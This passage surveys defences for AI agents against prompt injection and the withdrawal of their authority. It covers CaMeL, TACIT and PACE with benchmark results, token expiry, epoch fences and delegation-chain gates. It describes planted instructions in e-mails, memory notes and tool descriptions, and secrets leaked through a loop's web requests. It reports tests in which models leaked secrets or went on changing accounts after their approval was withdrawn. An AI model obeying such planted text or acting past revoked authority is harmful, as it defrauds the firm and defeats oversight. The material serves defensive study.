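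Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, criticise several parts of the design:

- CaMeL trusts the clerk's request, but the clerk may have pasted in text from somebody else.
- It doesn't check what the agent tells people. A summary could repeat a hidden instruction, and the clerk might follow it.
- Programs can leak secrets without passing them as arguments. A loop that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number reveals that number in the site's log.
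- Using two models means more calls. They estimate that reading ten e-mails could take more than ten seconds.
- Somebody has to write and maintain a policy function for every tool.

One paper suggests relaxing CaMeL's checks for low-risk actions. Reading open data would need only a basic check of where the arguments came from, while payments would keep the full check and also need strong approval from a person. This could make CaMeL more useful, but the paper reports no test of the revised system on AgentDojo.

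### When the plan needs another tool

Suppose the Alder Paper invoice is a scanned image. The planning model wrote its program before anybody knew this, so the program has no step for reading an image. The assistant finds a suitable text-recognition tool in a catalogue, but the planning model can't write a new program without learning what the tool does. If it reads the provider's description, a hostile provider could influence the plan, which the separation was meant to prevent.

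The host could preserve the separation by giving the planning model only the clerk's request and a description that somebody at the firm has reviewed. The stranger could still trigger the new plan by sending a scan, much like the attacker whose value determines the program's path. This does little harm if every tool that the new plan might use is safe for the task, but the text-recognition tool would still need a policy function before its first call. This is an inference from CaMeL's design, and the AgentDojo results don't test it because the agent there has its tools from the start.

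### TACIT: letting a compiler check the agent's code

Odersky and colleagues use capabilities in the object-capability sense. In their system, TACIT, an agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly. The type of each piece of code includes the capabilities it can use, and the compiler rejects any rule-breaking program before it runs. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification.

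TACIT wraps secret text in a container called `Classified`. The container's `map` operation runs a function on the text but accepts only pure functions, which can't use any capability. A function of type `String -> String` is pure, while one of type `String ->{f} String` can use the file `f`. The agent can therefore count the words in a secret contract, but the compiler rejects a function that also tries to write the contract to a file.

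The compiler accepts this program, adapted from one by Odersky and colleagues:

```
val terms = requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val contract = readClassified("alder.txt")
  chat("List the payment terms", contract)
}
println(terms)
```

The first line obtains access to one folder until the block ends. The `chat` function sends the contract to a separate, trusted local model that has no tools, and returns the answer in another `Classified` container. The last line shows the answer to the clerk, but the cloud model that wrote the program receives only `Classified(****)`.

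The compiler rejects this one:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/contracts"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("alder.txt").read()
later()
```

Here the block tries to return a function that reads the file after the block ends. That function's type would have to mention `fs`, which exists only inside the block, so the compiler rejects the code. The agent therefore can't save the folder capability for a later task.

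These guarantees require the compiler, the library of tools, the software that runs the programs and the local model all to work correctly. The compiler's tracking of capabilities is still experimental. In *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) report that the compiler had wrongly treated `Try`, which TACIT uses to contain errors, as pure. They corrected this and proved their revised model sound with the proof checker Lean 4.

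### What the TACIT experiments found

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project that included a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, sometimes by posing as an administrator. They ran every test twice, once with the secrets in plain text and once with the secrets in `Classified` containers.

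| Model | Secrets kept: plain → wrapped | Ordinary tasks completed: plain → wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% → 100% | 83.3% → 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.6% → 100% | 88.3% → 90.0% |

With plain text, MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 hostile requests. The wrapped versions leaked nothing, as expected from the design, because the cloud model never saw the secrets. Sonnet completed more tasks with the wrapped versions, but this is less informative because with plain text it often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack.

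Writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, and they had to retry at most 8% of their programs after a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

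On AgentDojo, one attack succeeded against TACIT in 1,926 trials, the same number as against CaMeL. The user had asked for one hotel, and the agent booked it but also quoted a planted review that recommended another. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task completion comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous for o4-mini-high. With that model, TACIT did worse in all four domains and completed 52.9% of workspace tasks to CaMeL's 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did better in banking and much better in travel, but worse in the other two.

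TACIT's protection of secrets doesn't solve the invoice problem. The compiler tracks which capabilities code uses, not where an ordinary string came from. If `pay` accepts an account number as text, a program that pays the stranger will compile. None of the 288 attacks in AgentDojo's banking domain succeeded, but the published comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how many the type checks stopped.

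A developer could close this gap by making `pay` accept only a `Payee` object, which agent code can obtain only from the firm's supplier list. Scala's safe mode, which TACIT uses for all agent code, forbids the language features that code could use to forge such an object. Code that passed the stranger's account number to `pay` would then fail to compile. This is a typed version of the payee table that a host could keep, and with either one the assistant could still pick the wrong supplier.

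### PACE: checking the call just before it runs

PACE, the system by Li and colleagues, lets the agent plan freely and checks each tool call immediately before it runs:

1. It freezes the call, so that the arguments can't change during the check.
2. It compares each argument with values that have already appeared in the task, to find out where the argument came from.
3. It uses a schema, a description of the tool written in advance, to list the call's effects. It refuses the call if the operation or any argument has no schema.
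4. A path check looks for a route from secret or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it proposes a way to cut the route, such as blocking the call.
5. An effect check compares the effects with what the user's authenticated request allows, including the resource, the arguments and the budget. Nothing that the model writes can widen this.
6. PACE carries out its decision and records the outcome, which it uses when checking later calls.

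The path check would block both the stranger's invoice and a genuine one, because both payments use details from an e-mail. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the effect check can overrule a block, so the outcome depends on what the clerk authorised. If the clerk wrote "Pay Alder Paper's bill", the effect check can compare the payment with Alder Paper's account number, provided that the firm's records supply it. "Pay this morning's invoices" doesn't name a payee, and the call alone doesn't show whom the clerk meant, so PACE can either refuse every payment or follow a broader rule that might let the stranger's through.

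Li and colleagues prove their strongest guarantees for a stricter version, in which the effect check can't restore a blocked call. Even for that version, the proof covers only effects that the schemas describe and values whose source the host can trace, so it excludes text that the model has recomposed in a way that hides its source. The tested version also lets some low-impact calls through when they fail the authorisation or budget check, so the tests don't measure the stricter version.

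### PACE on eight benchmarks

The main tests used Qwen-3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-5.6-luna. The table gives the attack success rate for the worst group of attacks, in percent, without a defence and then with PACE.

| Benchmark | Qwen | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 48.0 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 5.1 | 100.0 → 8.1 |
| AgentDyn | 32.5 → 0.0 | 19.5 → 0.1 | 19.5 → 0.0 |
| ASB | 88.5 → 0.4 | 74.1 → 10.5 | 81.1 → 8.8 |
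| WASP | 19.1 → 7.1 | 9.5 → 0.0 | 4.8 → 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | 79.1 → 0.0 | 52.3 → 3.1 | 50.5 → 30.8 |
| MCPTox | 32.5 → 0.0 | 56.5 → 2.6 | 86.9 → 2.7 |
| PASB | 85.0 → 0.0 | 92.5 → 5.0 | 97.5 → 2.5 |
| MSB | 38.8 → 2.5 | 100.0 → 3.8 | 98.8 → 3.8 |

PACE had the lowest attack success rate of all the defences in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. It reduced task completion by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full benchmarks. The drops in attack success are large, but Li and colleagues wrote policies and schemas for each benchmark before the final runs, and an office would have to do similar work for its own tools. Nearly a third of the worst InjecAgent attacks still succeeded with the GPT model.

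A smaller experiment, on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model, tested the parts separately. With the path check alone, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. With the effect check alone, again no attack succeeded, and the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks. On AgentDyn, the path check flagged 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%) for intervention. This is strong evidence that untrusted provenance alone is a poor reason to block a call, because ordinary work uses so much outside data. Checking what the user authorised was far more useful.

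The complete system also did worse here than on the full benchmarks. It cut task completion on AgentDyn from 66.7% to 33.3%, so the small losses on the full benchmarks may not hold for every mix of tasks.

Li and colleagues also ran an attack that adapted to the defence, with up to 50 attempts on each of 30 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as about 11%. All 30 attacks aimed at actions outside the user's authorisation, so the experiment doesn't cover the false invoice when the clerk has authorised payment of whatever arrives, which is harder to stop.

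### What each system has to know

| | CaMeL | TACIT | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that must be trustworthy | the user's request, the interpreter and the policy functions | the compiler, the tool library, the software that runs the code and the local model | the user's request, the schemas and the code that enforces decisions |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 77%, or 35–60% when Li and colleagues ran it | 40–69%, depending on the domain and model | 60–75% |
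| Needed for a new tool | a policy function that reads the tags on its arguments | a typed Scala method that states which capabilities the tool uses | a schema of its arguments and effects |
| If the agent finds the tool midway | the planning model has to write a new program | the agent can use it in its next program | the agent can call it at the next step |

The completion figures come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Only Li and colleagues ran both CaMeL and PACE on the same three models. CaMeL completed 35.1%, 60.0% and 57.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, while PACE completed 59.7%, 75.3% and 72.1%. No independent group has repeated this comparison yet.

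TACIT and PACE handle a tool found partway through a task more easily because they check each program or call as it arrives and don't need a complete plan at the start. However, the text-recognition tool would still be unusable until somebody supplied its typed method or schema. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write the Scala methods, with people reviewing them before use. Each of the two customer-service domains took a few hundred lines of code.

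Reviewing a skill when the firm installs it can't replace these checks. Li and colleagues describe two mail skills with identical code that sends whatever message the model writes. One skill's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, and the other's tell it to include a password. They prove that if a review can't distinguish two such skills, and the attacker can make the second one leak, the review can't soundly exempt either one from checks at runtime.

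All three systems also rely on a prewritten description of the tool. None would detect a provider changing the code behind an unchanged definition, as in the Daily Wallpaper example.

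## Lowering and withdrawing authority while an agent runs

Suppose the firm switches to another payments company. At noon on Friday the clerk removes the old payments tool, and its description disappears from the model's input. Removing the tool does not undo what the assistant did that morning, when it read the mail, saved notes about suppliers, started a sub-agent and sent the old company orders to make payments at four o'clock.

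A task's effects can continue after all the usual signs that it has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case much like the four o'clock orders. The clerk cancels the task and gets an acknowledgement, revokes the assistant's token and sees its process exit. But the company's queue accepted the orders before the cancellation, so a worker on the company's side still pays them. Under MCP, cancelling a long-running task only requests cooperation, and an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

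### What outlasts a removed tool

| What remains | What can reach it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and files the assistant has read | checks on where the host lets the data go next | copies that outsiders already have |
| Instructions left in memory | deleting the notes, or suspending the agent's rights when its memory changes | advice the model has reworded, if the host didn't record its source |
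| Tokens that have not expired | expiry, or a check wherever the token is used | calls the service has already carried out |
| Child agents and their tokens | a check of the whole delegation chain, or an epoch number (explained below) | children that use a service which checks neither |
| Orders waiting in a queue | a check just before the company pays | payments the company has already committed to |
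| Machines, keys and accounts created earlier | the broker that obtained them, or the provider | an account that no broker recorded |
| Saved checkpoints | comparing saved rights with current ones before restoring | copies kept outside the host |

Revocation can't take back information the agent has already stored, so that information needs separate controls on its use and release, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

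Instructions in memory are easier to overlook. A removed skill might leave behind a note such as "pay overdue invoices first, without asking". The note grants no authority, so it does little harm while the assistant has no payments tool. When the firm connects the new company's payments tool on Monday, the assistant could follow the old note and pay invoices without asking.

### How soon a withdrawal takes effect

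Expiry is the simplest method because nobody has to send a message. If a token lasts *L* seconds and the assistant makes a call every *d* seconds, it can make up to *L*/*d* calls after the clerk decides to withdraw the token. At one call every two seconds, a token good for an hour allows up to 1,800 more calls, and one good for thirty seconds allows 15. If each call can pay 80 euros, the firm could lose 144,000 euros with the hour-long token and 1,200 with the thirty-second one. The shorter token needs 120 renewals an hour instead of one, and the assistant stops working within thirty seconds if the issuer goes down. Each renewal also has to involve a fresh decision, because automatic renewal would let the assistant keep its authority after the clerk decides to withdraw it.

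A revocation list names the tokens that a service should refuse. If the payments company fetches a new list every minute, the assistant can make up to 30 calls before the company learns of the withdrawal. The list may also miss tokens derived from the cancelled one. Macaroons avoid this second problem because every narrowed copy keeps the original identifier, but cancelling that identifier stops all the copies at once, as revoking a shared forwarder does.

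An epoch number lets a system withdraw a whole family of rights without listing them. In the system that Zhu and Wang describe, every right derived from the clerk's grant records the grant's current epoch, say 4. To withdraw the grant, a central ledger moves to epoch 5 and issues nothing more under epoch 4. The queued orders already have their authorisation, so to stop them, each service that can cause an effect must also install a "fence", a rule that refuses anything from epoch 4. The delay is the time the slowest service takes to install its fence.

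The tests ran on one computer with a worker process that had already scheduled an action. The action went through in both runs with cancellation alone, and in the run where the ledger changed epoch but the service had no fence. It failed in both runs with a fence. A restart didn't restore the old right, and a process that had opened the ledger before the change couldn't use it either. All 17 test cases gave the expected result. The tests used no language model or outside service, so they support the logic of the design but don't show how quickly real companies would install the fences.

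An online check queries the approval service before every protected action, but a clerk might still withdraw approval for a payment after the check and before the payment is made. Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this kind of gap in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, using one service for approvals and another for the records an agent could change. Ordinary rechecks let through every change whose approval was withdrawn after the check. The paper proposes a system called CommitGate, in which the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action, and the records service uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change.

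A reservation can remain valid after authority is withdrawn, until it expires, so reservations should be short. In one setup, sixteen workers acted at once on separate records, with the services on two cloud machines. About 97% of actions finished when reservations lasted 100 milliseconds, and all finished when they lasted 300. The complete process typically took about 57 milliseconds, under 3% of the two seconds between the assistant's calls.

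The check must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose the clerk approves an invoice, then approves a corrected version and withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live, and the second is for the current version, so a check that tests for a live approval and an approval of the current version separately would allow the payment. Santos-Grueiro constructed cases of this kind but found none among the product flaws the paper reviews.

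| Method | Delay before calls stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | up to the rest of the token's life | frequent renewals |
| Revocation list | until each service fetches the new list | distributing the list and tracing derived tokens |
| Epoch number | until each service installs the fence | stops everything under the grant unless somebody reauthorises it |
| Online check | almost none, if the check and the action are one step | a message for every action, and no work during an outage |

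For payments, the online check seems worth its small delay. Short expiry suits reading mail, where a few extra calls do less damage and an outage at the approval service shouldn't stop office work.

### Telling the agent

The host could also tell the model that the clerk has withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro measured how much this helps by changing an approval, or a fact it depended on, while five models were working. The models were told to act only while the approval and its conditions still held, and each faced 36 such changes in each experimental condition. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority when no gate stopped it.

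| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. In 22 of the 36 cases in the first column, the model had no way to discover the change, so not all of them show disobedience. The last column is more worrying because GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. A notice works well with the stronger models if it arrives in time, but a withdrawal can always come after the model's last check, so the service still has to check.

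### Authority that an agent can earn

A firm may want to lower an agent's authority for a while and restore it later, or start low and raise it as the agent proves reliable. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose rules for both. A grant fixes an authority ceiling *B*, a starting authority *P*₀ within it, and a list of the kinds of change the grant can survive. For the office, it might begin:

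```
B  = {read mail, write folder, pay up to 500}
P₀ = {read mail, write folder}
```

Authority may shrink at any time without anyone's permission. It may grow only when the evidence named in the grant is present, and swapping one right for another counts as growth. Whatever the host proposes, the monitor keeps only the part inside the ceiling:

```
new authority = proposed authority ∩ B
```

Only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

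The list of permitted changes determines which changes a grant survives. Zhang and Zhang name six kinds of change: to the model, its instructions or its memory; to its tools; to its sub-agents; to the stage of the task; to the sources that influence it; and to the security checks themselves. The clerk's grant might survive an ordinary new note in memory but not a change of model supplier. After such a change the monitor suspends the grant, even if the new model's requests stay within the ceiling, because the clerk never approved that model.

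Suppose the firm lets the assistant pay up to 50 after it has filed twenty invoices correctly, and up to 500 after twenty correct payments. A stranger who controls the assistant through planted instructions can have it file twenty invoices correctly, pay twenty small bills correctly and then send him 500. The records that raised the assistant's limit would all be true, so keeping them on another computer wouldn't prevent this.

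Zhang and Zhang generalize this argument. They start with the agent's present authority, add whatever it could unlock with evidence it can produce under that authority, and repeat until nothing new appears. If the agent can produce all the evidence, this process reaches the ceiling, and the firm has guaranteed only that payments won't exceed 500, even on the first day, when the assistant can't pay at all. To guarantee a lower limit, the firm must make every route to larger payments require something the session can't bring about, such as an accountant's signature or an independent audit.

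This is convincing as a claim about the worst case, but success records can still be useful. An honest but clumsy assistant would do less damage while its limit was low, and the clerk would have time to notice mistakes. Even if the records were worthless, the assistant would get no more than the ceiling allows. Letting a good record raise the ceiling itself would be a mistake. The same objection applies to AgentCap's trust score wherever a higher score unlocks a call.

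A success record can also count misconduct as success. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark, and withdrew the agent's approval just before its first change to a customer's account. Without a gate to enforce the withdrawal, four of the five models still completed all three tasks. The benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the shop's database.

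Earned authority also tends to stay high, because it remains true that the agent succeeded in the past. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any right that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last stage of the task. This reduces everyday exposure but not the guaranteed maximum, since the agent can earn the right back the same way.

The paper reports no experiments, so it has no figures on how often its rules would stop an attack or interrupt harmless work. Its proof also requires a monitor that detects every relevant change. In the paper's counterexample, an agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its permitted tests with the output directed to an outside server, but the monitor receives only a request to run tests. The user also still has to decide how high to set the ceiling.

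### When trust in one agent changes

Suppose the assistant starts an invoice agent, which starts a payment agent. If a planted instruction takes over the assistant, the payment agent still has a valid token. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate what an agent received through delegation, *D*, from what it may use now, *E*:

```
E = D ∩ C ∩ K
```

*C* is what the current mode of this branch of work allows, and *K* is what the firm's policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and of the agents above it. A gate outside the models works this out for each request. Because *E* is an intersection, no report about any agent can extend *E* beyond *D*.

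A problem with the top agent affects the agents below it. If a monitor reports that the assistant is "degraded", the policy might let the payment agent keep reading the supplier list but refuse its payments. The payment agent's token stays the same. If the gate needs a report on the assistant and has none, or only an old one, it refuses the payment.

A problem in one agent can also affect the agent above it. If the payment agent reads a planted instruction, the gate can put its branch into "restricted" or "jail" mode, where it might be able to read approved files but not write, publish or delegate. The gate also reassesses what the invoice agent does on that branch, since its work may depend on the payment agent's results. It doesn't treat the invoice agent as compromised everywhere, and an unrelated mail-sorting agent can keep running.

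Khan and Syed argue for five properties, including the limit set by *D* and the separation of branches, and work through six example decisions by hand. They report no measurements, so the paper shows what the rules imply but not whether the rules would contain a real attack.

The design depends on an outside monitor to detect when something is wrong with an agent. If the monitor misses the planted instruction, the payment agent keeps all its rights. If it reacts to every suspicious e-mail, a stranger can block the firm's payments, which is also possible with AgentCap's trust score. Limiting the response to one branch reduces that damage, but branches can be less separate than they appear in the delegation record. For example, if the mail-sorting agent reads a folder that the jailed agent wrote to an hour earlier, the planted text may already have reached it.

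### Stop, finish or undo

*Agent-ZTA* doesn't cancel operations already in progress, so the firm needs another rule for those. Tallam lists six ways to interrupt an agent besides allowing or refusing an action: pause it, refer the matter to a person, narrow its rights, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. The right choice depends on how far the work has progressed and why the clerk is withdrawing authority.

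For a payment, the dividing line is what Zhu and Wang call the commitment, the point after which the payment can proceed without another authorisation decision. This suggests the following responses:

| Where the payment stands | Response |
|---|---|
| The assistant has drafted it | discard it |
| It is waiting in the company's queue | have the company refuse it before committing |
| The company has committed to it | let it settle, record it and consider asking for a refund |
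| The company has paid, but the receipt isn't filed | file the receipt |
| Nobody knows whether the company has paid | ask the company, and don't send it again |

Stopping at once would be wrong in the fourth case, because without the receipt somebody might pay the bill twice. If the withdrawal is routine, the host can leave the assistant one short-lived right to write that receipt. If the clerk suspects a stranger controls the assistant, the clerk or a small fixed program should write it instead.

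Undoing an action also takes authority, so once the assistant has lost its own, someone else has to ask for the refund. Some effects can't be undone at all. Database designers have long used compensating actions to reverse the earlier steps of a failed task, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that no such action can reverse a disclosure. The host should therefore check most strictly before an agent sends private data, because withdrawing authority afterwards helps least in that case.

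An agent that loses permission for one action can use a permitted alternative. In another test by Santos-Grueiro, coding agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix after they had lost approval for the live system without being told. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made twelve attempts with a gate in place, and none reached the live system. In eleven, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate approval, as its instructions suggested. When the service checked only that the code hadn't changed, all twelve unauthorised publications went through, and the code passed its tests each time. An accounts assistant could have a similar fallback, such as putting unpaid bills in a folder for the clerk.

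Some of the work may also belong to somebody else. If the warehouse manager uses the same payment agent, shutting it down would stop her orders along with the clerk's. Zhu and Wang let a job continue if another current grant is enough to authorise it, but the host must decide again for that exact job and record that it no longer depends on the clerk's grant.

The system gives the clerk one of three answers: the old authority can cause nothing new, something is still live, or nobody can tell. When nobody can tell, the system never treats a timeout as proof that the old authority can cause nothing new. If the old payments company offers no way to block an order or check what happened to it, the clerk will have to watch the bank account.
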